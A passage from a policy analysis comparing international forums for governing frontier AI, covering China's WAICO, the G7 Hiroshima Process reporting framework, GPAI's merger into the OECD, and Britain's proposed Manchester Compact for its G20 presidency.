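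Cihon and colleagues think that a well-designed central body could be better than a scattered system, but that a badly designed one would be worse. For now, they recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, take steps to work together, and fill gaps without being told to. These bodies have left at least one gap, since no forum has taken responsibility for following up on the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul but never published.

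Other scholars assume that a single institution is not achievable. They call a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a regime complex. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argue that such a set, if it meets certain standards, has advantages over any comprehensive system governments could realistically agree on, chiefly because it is easier to adapt. In a lecture of the same title, Keohane (2010) conceded that an ideal comprehensive system would be better, but called regime complexes "the best we can do under present political circumstances". The standards are demanding. In a summary, Harvard's Belfer Center lists coherence, effectiveness and accountability among them and says that the climate arrangements of the time fell short.

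AI governance now fits that description. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several institutions would govern AI, rather than one. Guey and colleagues cite an inventory of more than a hundred, with little division of labour between them.

Flexibility has let AI safety institutes work together without waiting for a hundred governments to agree on what a dangerous model is. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, the American and British institutes agreed to test frontier models together and share evaluation data. Singapore and Canada later signed their own agreements with Britain, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

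The same freedom allows forum shopping, in which a government or company takes an issue to whichever forum suits it, or sets up a new one. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman, Furendal and colleagues expected forum shopping to produce legal inconsistencies in AI. In an early case, however, it rescued the international panel on AI that Canada and France had proposed in 2018. After the United States blocked the panel in the G7 in 2019, its supporters moved the negotiations to the OECD. These led to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020, in a form that the United States could accept. Cihon and colleagues note that powerful states, above all the United States, have led most successful moves of this kind.

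The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one weighs central institutions in the abstract and the other asks what governments would accept. The second approach is more useful for the AI summits. Merging the summits into an existing forum would still leave a hundred or so other bodies, so it would bring none of the authority of a World Trade Organization. But it could bring the forum's drawbacks, such as slow negotiations at the UN or narrow membership at the G7. The case for a merger therefore depends on which forum is chosen, and general arguments for consolidation add little to it.

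### China's conference and its new organisation

China has gone furthest in building its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in 2025. On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it, and eight more signed at the end of the month. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists all 37.

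The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan, none of which belongs to the G7 or the OECD. India did not sign, nor did Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates, the next two summit hosts. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya are among the 37 signatories. Thirteen of the 37 are African, although participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought that few African countries had joined.

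Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation will deal only with civilian AI. Its Council makes decisions, its Secretariat is in Shanghai, and members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. Any state may apply to join. The Council seeks consensus, but if it can't reach one, it decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 29 founders ratified, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes could pass a decision.

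The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, so the organisation can start quickly and perhaps very small. Magliveras warns that it could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement. The agreement's purposes mostly concern access, training and matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, though they also include addressing AI risks together.

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, see WAICO as an attempt by dissatisfied states to build an institution on their own terms. Before the signing, they predicted that most members would be developing countries and that there would be no political conditions for entry. Both predictions came true. They also expected little overlap with GPAI, whose members say they share democratic values. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, but most WAICO signatories are not in GPAI. They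 think WAICO may work best as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to the UN.

A more wary comment from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far, but still recommends that Europe watch which states follow Serbia. Western suspicion is understandable, but the conference went further on frontier AI than the New Delhi Declaration did. The chair's statement, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), asks leading companies to develop AI prudently, ensure "the safe deployment of frontier models" and guard against systemic risks. It also calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. The statement commits only the chair, and hardly any of the American companies it was presumably aimed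 at attended, but it is some evidence that China would discuss frontier AI if another forum raised it.

### Six questions for any new home

Governments that merge two forums risk losing only what the forums don't have in common. At their best, the AI summits have differed from other forums in who attended, what they discussed and what companies promised. Their main weakness has been a lack of continuity. These points suggest six questions to ask about any forum that might take over the summits' work.

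1. Are the United States and China both inside? They have the most advanced AI companies, and an agreement on frontier risk without either would leave out much of the problem. Membership on paper is not enough. Their delegates have to be senior enough to commit their governments to something.

2. Can companies make commitments there? Velasco argues that the Seoul commitments could not have come out of the G7 or G20, because those are meetings of states. That seems too strong, since the G7 has its own code of conduct for developers and invited AI executives to Évian. It is more convincing for the three Chinese companies, one of which signed in Seoul and two later. The question should therefore include which companies would come.

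3. Does the mandate reach frontier-AI risk? A forum for AI in general can drop the subject whenever other topics crowd it out, as the New Delhi summit did. A written mandate or a standing working group is better protection than a sympathetic chair.

4. Does it bring leaders? Testing methods do not need a prime minister. But a chief executive is likely to take a promise to heads of government more seriously than one to officials, and only leaders can settle a dispute between ministries at home.

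5. Does work survive a change of chair? The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks lapsed in Paris, and the next host did not set another. A new home needs permanent staff, a budget or at least a reporting cycle that carries on when a new presidency has other interests.

6. Do excluded states accept it? Most countries will be outside any small group, and some can start a forum of their own. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Governments may settle for less than a seat, such as a right to be consulted or to join particular projects, but somebody has to ask them before the merger.

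The questions can also be tested on WAICO, although it is not one of the four candidates. It would have the permanent secretariat that the AI summits lack, and its purposes are broad enough to include civilian frontier risk. Xi Jinping opened the conference where it was launched, and the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, but WAICO's Council does not have to meet at that level. The agreement lets companies give money with the Council's approval, but that is not the same as making safety promises. The United States is not a member. An organisation can therefore have a treaty, staff and open membership and still be unable to replace what the Bletchley summit did.

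## Moving the work to the G7's Hiroshima Process and the OECD

Of the four forums, the G7 and the OECD have the most practice in getting AI companies to explain how they manage risk. G7 governments request work, and the OECD's staff in Paris carry it out. Their joint project on advanced AI, the Hiroshima Process, is named after the city where Japan hosted the G7 in May 2023. It began about six months before the first AI summit and has continued through three changes of G7 presidency.

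### From principles to published answers

The Hiroshima Process starts from two voluntary texts. The International Guiding Principles are for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The International Code of Conduct is for developers and lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to write technical standards. G7 leaders agreed to both texts on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the American policy group CAIDP.

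The G7 needed only five months for this, perhaps because the OECD had already done much of the thinking. In 2019 the OECD's members adopted its AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The principles call for AI to respect human rights, to be transparent, robust and safe, and to have someone accountable for it. The G20 soon based its own AI principles on them. The OECD's staff and outside experts have since produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking AI incidents, according to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings.

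In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, promised to monitor whether companies apply the code. They gave the job to the OECD, which tested a questionnaire that summer, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains. The OECD launched the final version in February 2025 at the Paris AI summit, part of the series that the G7's main AI project might now replace.

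*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework. Companies answered 39 questions in seven sections, on matters such as how they identify risks, who in the company is responsible for those risks and how they protect their systems from theft or attack. Answers could be any length. The OECD publishes them in full under each company's name and encourages annual updates. Its staff do not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit, according to a disclaimer above the list of reports.

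The Hiroshima Process also has a Friends Group that extends beyond the G7 and had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026. Its members, including Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, support the aims of the process and can encourage their own companies to report. A parallel group of 27 companies and international organisations helps them do so. Joining the Friends Group requires very little of a government, but the G7 still decides what the code contains and what the OECD should do next.

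### Who answers and who stays away

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. It launched a simpler version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026, and 31 organisations answered between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Four more reports appeared in November, bringing the second cycle's total to 35 so far. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations reported again, counting an unnamed American entry that seems to be Google's.

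Much of the growth came from France. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Japan started the process, and Japanese organisations filed nine of the first 25 reports. Holding the presidency evidently helps a country recruit its own companies. The effect can last, since Japanese organisations still filed eight reports in 2026, three years after Japan's presidency.

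The most advanced developers make up a small part of the list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have reported in both cycles, Amazon only in 2025 and Cohere only in 2026. Meta, xAI, Mistral and all Chinese companies have never reported. The list also includes consultancies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, which has reported twice.

Six of the twenty companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul have filed a Hiroshima report with the OECD: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six also have a safety framework. None of the eight signatories without a framework for severe risks has filed a report, so the Hiroshima Process has not reached the companies that failed to meet their Seoul commitments.

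To take part in the process, a company has to be based in a member country of the OECD or of GPAI, or in another country that has adhered to the OECD's AI Principles. This appears to rule out companies based in China, including the three that signed in Seoul. Mistral is eligible. When the OECD (2026) announced version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, including Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November, but these three had not.

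Companies still have time to submit reports because the OECD has moved its deadline. In May it asked companies that wanted to be included in its next analysis to report by 1 September 2026. By late November it was accepting reports until 15 January 2027. The later date may well produce a better analysis. But a company that misses it is only left out of a study, whereas the Seoul deadline was tied to a summit.

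### What the answers have revealed

The OECD's own first analysis was fairly favourable. *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers the first 20 organisations, and the OECD (2025) said in a summary that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more secure, using methods such as adversarial testing, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the answers varied widely and that companies often cited EU law as an influence. If EU law is behind many of the practices, the Hiroshima Process made them visible but deserves less credit for bringing them about.

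Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI (110 replied) and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed those with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models, so readers often can't compare two companies. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety testing but rarely gave error rates or other results, and many did not separate what they already do from what they plan.

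Bogen and colleagues found that large developers under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than smaller companies, because they link to documents they have already published. This is reasonable for the company, but a linked page can change after the report is filed. The lack of detail was also partly due to the questions, many of which a company could answer truthfully by saying whether it does something, without explaining how.

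Writing a report seems to help the organisations, which use the exercise to find gaps and settle who is responsible for what. But researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants and heard objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports, according to Bogen and colleagues. The G7 would probably have to overrule such objections if it wanted to use the reports to hold companies to their promises.

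Version 2.0 fixes some of these problems. It adds tick-box answers to several questions, so readers can count how many organisations follow a practice, and it asks about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The results are already more informative. Of the 31 organisations that reported by September 2026, 26 build or use agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, where most of the danger lies. No summit has produced figures like these, but they are based on the organisations' own accounts, and the OECD does not test anyone's agents.

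### The lunch at Évian

The Hiroshima Process works through officials and questionnaires. The G7 summit in Évian, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, tested whether leaders could also deal with AI companies directly. The leaders adopted nine statements, which Macron (2026) listed at the close in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. The statements covered subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, and none was about AI alone.

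The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks with supervisors and technology companies, and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement. Both groups meet regularly, so follow-up is more likely than after most summit declarations. But finance ministers and cyber experts are unlikely to spend much time on biological weapons or on humans losing control of AI, which were among the concerns that made Bletchley unusual.

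On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch of about 110 minutes with AI executives. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) lists twelve participating companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The hosts had invited at least one company from every G7 country and one from India. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) interprets this as a sign that the other countries do not want to depend on the United States. Five of the twelve companies have filed Hiroshima reports. The lunch also gave the leaders direct contact with companies that have not, including Meta and Mistral.

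The executives made different proposals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an international body, led by the United States and supported by the leading companies, that would set technical standards and could revise them every quarter. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a coalition of democracies, also led by the United States, to control access to the technology and "isolate common adversaries" such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI disagreed with Amodei on access and warned against giving AI companies too much control, according to *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman proposed a permanent international body to set testing standards and give impartial advice on risks.

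They did agree that common standards would be good. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum where democracies would work on safety standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). He added that standards could help other countries keep access to frontier models. Access was a pressing matter because the leaders were also discussing a "trusted partners" scheme for American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Macron described a similar platform for democracies and said ministers would meet in September to finalise the work.

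Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) is the most direct reply. It recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone enforces them, since companies could ignore a voluntary standard whenever it became expensive. It also recommends standards for how companies behave in the market, such as whether they give smaller developers fair access to computing power, because purely technical standards would mostly solve the companies' own problem of differing national rules. Google and Meta both donate to Brookings and had executives at the lunch, but they would probably not have asked for these conditions.

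The commentary offers the Financial Action Task Force as a model. The G7 founded it in 1989 to write rules against money laundering, and countries that ignore those rules can end up on a blacklist that makes banks wary of them. The commentary's second model, the Basel Committee on banking, fits less well. The commentary credits the G7 with creating it after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bank governors from the Group of Ten set it up in 1974. The task force is the best precedent for giving the summits' work to the G7 and the OECD, because it began as a small club, has its secretariat at the OECD and now includes China. But China joined only in 2007, after 18 years. AI companies release new frontier models every few months, so an AI body may not be able to wait that long for China.

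### Can the G7 replace what the summits did with companies?

An American president attended the lunch at Évian, but not the Paris or New Delhi summits. The conversation also seems to have been more concrete than the one in New Delhi, because the leaders could offer the common rules and market access that the companies wanted.

No company promised anything at Évian, however. Governments had made the demands in Seoul, but at Évian they considered the companies' proposal. The G7 could quite easily reverse this by using its meeting with executives to strengthen its reporting system, which it has not done so far. Leaders could, for example, have asked Meta and Mistral, which were both at the table, when they would file a Hiroshima report, and the OECD could have published the answer.

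### How GPAI joined the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France started, merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. That merger is the closest precedent for merging the AI summits into an existing body.

GPAI had grown quickly, from 15 founding members to 29, but the Brookings paper *A new institution for governing AI?* describes three weaknesses in the partnership. First, research centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the expert groups, so the other members felt that GPAI belonged to Canada and France. Second, GPAI struggled to raise money, because governments find it hard to pay for another government's centre and because it had attracted members partly by promising low costs. Its staff changed often as a result. Third, many of the experts thought they would recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments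 would do that and that GPAI should make practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little that anyone used.

GPAI had to decide on its future because the agreement under which the OECD hosted its secretariat was expiring. The agreement, with Canada and France, was due to end in December 2023. The members could not agree on a new one, so they extended it by six months, to 30 June 2024. According to GPAI (2024), the paper that set out the merger, a working group that began with 18 members then met five times and came up with two options. GPAI could keep its structure and find a secretariat elsewhere, or combine with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. Its executive council chose the second option in March 2024. On 26 June the council approved the final terms and gave ministers two days to object in writing.

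| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 | 44 countries at first; now 46 and the EU |
| Secretariat | Separate, with the OECD as host | Part of the OECD |
| Yearly fee | €54,000 | €20,000 for members that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget |
| Experts | GPAI's group and the OECD's network worked separately | One community, now more than 500 people |
| Research centres | Montreal and Paris oversaw the expert groups | Montreal, Paris and Tokyo propose and run projects but do not vote |
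| Decisions | GPAI's own councils | Consensus of all members, under OECD rules of procedure |

The most important term was that all members would take part "on an equal footing", whether or not they belonged to the OECD. India, Brazil and Senegal therefore have the same say as Germany over what the partnership works on and which countries may join. Their citizens were also to become eligible for jobs in the secretariat. But only OECD members adopt the OECD's overall budget, which ultimately includes the partnership's.

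The expert groups also merged. Members nominate experts to the combined community, and the chairs of its working groups sit in the partnership's main assembly as observers. The three centres survived because their home countries still pay for them. Each has a seat on the steering group, and they can run projects outside the official programme under a related but separate brand. This was a sensible compromise because it gave Canada and France a reason to accept losing control at no cost to the other members.

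The members gained lower fees, a single secretariat and a direct route from expert work to OECD policy. Brookings predicted in September 2024 that the combination would be much stronger than its two parts and that the new GPAI was large enough to avoid being seen as exclusive. The first prediction is hard to check, although GPAI is still active, and its ministers met alongside the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The second looks doubtful. GPAI had 44 member countries at the merger (OECD, 2024), and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46. The only additions seem to be Malta and Saudi Arabia. China's new organisation in Shanghai signed up 37 countries within a month. Signing a founding agreement is easier than meeting GPAI's conditions, which include a record of promoting AI grounded in human rights, but the difference in recruitment is large.

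GPAI's main loss was the chance to become the independent scientific panel on AI that Canada had first intended. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's panel have since taken up that role.

The merger gives some reason to think the AI summits could also be folded into the OECD. It took less than a year from the failure of the hosting talks, kept a name that members cared about, and required no new treaty. But GPAI was a much easier case. It had members who could approve the terms, whereas the AI summits have only guests. Its secretariat was already in the OECD's building, and most of its members already belonged to the OECD, while most countries that went to New Delhi do not. It also had a contract with an end date, which forced the members to choose. The summits have no such deadline, though 2029, which has no announced host, might come to serve as one.

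### How the pair measures up

Successive G7 presidencies, working with the OECD, have continued each other's work on AI more consistently than the AI summit hosts have. Japan began the Hiroshima Process, Italy had the questionnaire drawn up, and the OECD launched it under Canada's presidency and revised it under France's. This is probably because the OECD has permanent staff, who needed no new instructions to keep collecting reports. The Brookings commentary on GPAI estimates that any new international AI body would need at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Using the OECD would avoid most of that cost.

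The Hiroshima Process's mandate to deal with "advanced AI systems" is a weaker point in its favour than it sounds, because the OECD defines these as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. That describes almost any AI, which is why a school can file a report. Version 2.0 aims especially to attract small and medium-sized companies, so the process is widening much as the summits did, and for equally understandable reasons. The OECD could counter this by giving frontier developers a separate section with harder questions, such as where their risk thresholds are and whether a model has come close to one.

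Leaders would take part only through the G7, since GPAI's highest-level meeting is for ministers. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027 and decide how much time the leaders spend on AI. The OECD could continue the questionnaire without the leaders, but companies would be under less pressure to answer it.

### China and the countries without a vote

China does not belong to the G7, the OECD or GPAI, but the G7 can still talk to China when it needs Chinese cooperation, and could invite it as a guest. On 11 June 2026, G7 members and partners held a videoconference with China about imbalances in the world economy, which Macron said was the first such meeting in over 20 years.

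At Évian, Macron wanted to keep frontier models out of the hands of authoritarian regimes, Amodei wanted to isolate China, and Trump told reporters that America was ahead of China on AI. A forum organised around keeping technology from China will find it hard to invite Chinese officials to discuss the safety of that technology. Governments may have good reasons to limit access, but they would still need somewhere else to discuss accidents and the loss of human control, which could affect everyone regardless of who built the system.

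Developing countries complain instead that they can't vote on the rules. They can join the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, or attend a G7 summit as partners if that year's host invites them, but neither gives them a vote. GPAI is more open, but Senegal is its only African member, and every existing member has to agree before another country can join. The United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 AI summit, belongs to the Friends Group but not to GPAI.

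Supporters usually answer that small groups of similar countries agree faster, and that others can join later. Brookings gives the example of the OECD's AI Principles, which grew out of G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017. More than 50 countries eventually accepted them. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) also favors a network of bodies over a single one. The network approach supports keeping the Hiroshima Process small, but it is also an argument against replacing the summits with that process.

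The Hiroshima Process has been faster at producing texts than results. The G7 wrote its code of conduct in five months, but the OECD did not publish the first full batch of company reports until a year and a half later. The Seoul commitments, which had no staff, produced results sooner.

The G7 countries are also less alike on AI than the argument assumes. The United States blocked the first plan for GPAI, and it joined Britain in refusing to sign the Paris statement that the other five supported. On 12 June 2026, three days before Évian, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice. Bitter describes how this drew the other members' attention to their dependence on American technology. On the morning of the lunch, Chan (2026) had reported growing European calls for technological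 independence in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Seven governments can compromise faster than 193, but if the disagreement is between Washington and the other six, a smaller group will still have it.

It is also unclear whether G7 members want their group to take over the summits. At the Évian lunch, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, praised the Hiroshima Process and then said that Japan would work with other countries and companies "with a view to hosting an AI Summit in Japan". She gave no date and did not say whether the summit would belong to the existing series. Still, Japan, which started the Hiroshima Process, apparently thinks an AI summit is worth holding as well.

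## Moving the work to the G20

The United States, China, India and the EU all belong to the G20, whose leaders already hold a summit every year. Britain, which started the AI summits in 2023, takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026 and wants to use it to reach an agreement on frontier AI. The British government has not described this as a merger, but if the plan works, then without anyone deciding to end the AI summits, the G20 would take over their most important political work.

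### How a subject becomes leaders' text

Officials from all the members discuss the presidency's chosen subjects in working groups, for example on the digital economy or research, and ministers then meet to approve a text. Finance ministers and central bank governors have met separately since 1999, nine years before the first leaders' summit. International organisations such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) write many of the background papers, because the G20 has no staff to write them.

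Every leader also has a personal representative, called a sherpa. The sherpas negotiate the leaders' declaration line by line and often finish only hours before the summit. They reuse much of what the ministers have agreed, so a country that wants a sentence in the declaration usually has to start arguing for it months earlier.

G20 members do not vote. If one objects, the chair can weaken the text, record the objection or publish a statement in the chair's own name. In early September 2026, China agreed to only part of a finance ministers' statement because it objected to wording on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

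Even a unanimous declaration has no legal force. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, argues that the wording still matters because governments cite it when they act at home. That seems right for general principles, which a ministry can quote to support a policy it already wants. The wording is less likely to persuade a government that dislikes the policy.

### South Africa's task force

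South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025 and set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. Its main concern was that poorer countries, especially in Africa, should share in the benefits of AI. The digital ministers' meeting in Cape Town that September had similar priorities. The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025) ties digital technology to the UN's development goals and to human rights, and also mentions safety and security. South Africa issued the text as a chair's statement, which usually means the members could not all agree.

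The United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg two months later and objected to any joint declaration. The leaders who came adopted one anyway, though Argentina did not endorse it. President Trump then announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami. So the G20 can publish a declaration without the United States, but one on frontier AI would leave out most of the leading developers.

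### Washington asks for no new institutions

The American presidency reversed the emphasis. On 1 September 2026, as G20 ministers gathered in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would ask the other members not to set up any new institutions to govern AI. Stan calls the request "procedural rather than substantive". If the United States could persuade the others not to create a body that might write rules, it would not have to argue about what the rules said. Canada had indicated beforehand that it would argue for more balance between innovation and public safety.

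The ministers reached a consensus after two days. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six subjects:

- policies that favour innovation
- technology for opportunity and prosperity
- a skilled technical workforce
- intellectual property and AI
- technical standards
- industrial investment and supply chains

None of these headings refers to severe risks from frontier AI.

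The ministers also adopted a shorter text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), on how governments should treat new technology from research to widespread use. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the ministers recommended relying on existing sector rules where possible and writing new ones only for what is truly novel. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* describes the result as a call to avoid rules that would hinder companies' innovation.

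Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was pleased that "all 20 countries" had agreed, and told reporters that members sometimes stay out of a consensus just to make a point. The agreement shows that the United States and China can still approve the same text on AI, which they did not do in Paris in 2025. But this text was fairly easy for both to accept, since every government wants growth and investment.

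At the meeting, Jiang Chenghua, a Chinese vice minister of commerce, said that the UN should be the main channel for setting international AI standards and that open-source technology would help close the gap between countries, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Because the United States does not want new bodies and China prefers the UN, Britain will have to find a way to carry out an agreement without creating a new body or relying on the UN.

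### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, announced in September that Britain would seek a global agreement on AI during its G20 presidency. He thought Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he also said governments, rather than technology companies, should make the biggest decisions.

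The plan became more specific on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to build better AI without human involvement. A letter from the UK AI Security Institute had prompted the warning. The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain, but believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. G20 leaders would sign it at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, five months after the Geneva AI summit.

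The compact covers some of the same ground as the Bletchley Declaration but asks for more.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Manchester Compact (as proposed in November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Warned that advanced systems might not follow human intentions | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in |
| Disclosure | Encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities | Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly |
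| Checks | Gave developers a strong responsibility to test their systems | Independent experts check how developers manage the risks |
| Benefits | AI should be used for good and for all | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it |

At Bletchley, governments mostly described a danger and agreed to study it. The compact is about what developers should do. Its third guardrail goes furthest, because it would no longer leave companies to judge their own work. Burnham told the committee that the experts might even be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

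The four guardrails include no rule for when to stop developing a model, although Burnham's warning was about systems that people might fail to control. In Seoul, companies promised to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe enough. The negotiators could add such a rule during 2027, but it would be the hardest part to agree on.

The compact is still only a list of aims. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the leaders meet in Miami. Britain's first task will be to secure agreement on technical standards for advanced AI, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news report on an analysis by Politico. Britain has an advantage because it has more testers than anyone else. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according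 to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, which could make independent checks affordable for governments that have no testers.

### Who supports the compact and who resists it

The clearest support so far comes from inside Britain. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham about AI, welcomed the four principles, which resemble those in a parliamentary report published two weeks earlier. Burnham also said that people in the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him that governments needed to step in. Byrne was less sure that the companies would accept the consequences, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

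China has not endorsed the compact, but its leaders already use similar language about human control. At talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already found that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the Bletchley summit, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of control. The first guardrail should therefore be acceptable to Beijing. Letting independent experts into Chinese laboratories would be a much larger concession, particularly if they worked to standards written in London.

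The main resistance comes from the White House. In September 2026 Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That month he also said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this even with Xi's position. In October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). Later, in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation.

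A few openings remain. Trump's accord with the companies suggests that he objects less to promises than to regulation, and the compact could be written as a set of promises. The American government has also proposed an AI incident alert system to China, so it evidently sees some use in governments telling each other when something goes wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

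The Carolina Principles may help too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, cited drone deliveries as a technology that needed new rules because the existing aviation rules did not fit. An AI system that designs its own successor is surely at least as novel. Britain could argue that the compact applies Washington's own principles, and point out that independent checks by existing institutes would not require a new institution.

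Britain also has problems at home. Enikos mentions disagreements within the government and a tight timetable, and Barker (2026) warns in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's first four months in office suggest the timetable could change dramatically. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government also wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Although it can reasonably argue that a British law would have little effect on developers elsewhere, it will be asking others to accept independent checks that it does not yet require by law, and a government that dislikes the compact is likely to point this out.

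Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to lead on global guardrails, but says that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. If consensus proves impossible, Burnham could invite willing governments to sign the compact separately in Manchester. Many of the countries that signed in Bletchley would probably join, but without the United States the compact would resemble the Paris statement, and the G20 would have contributed little beyond a place to sign it.

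### What survives a change of chair

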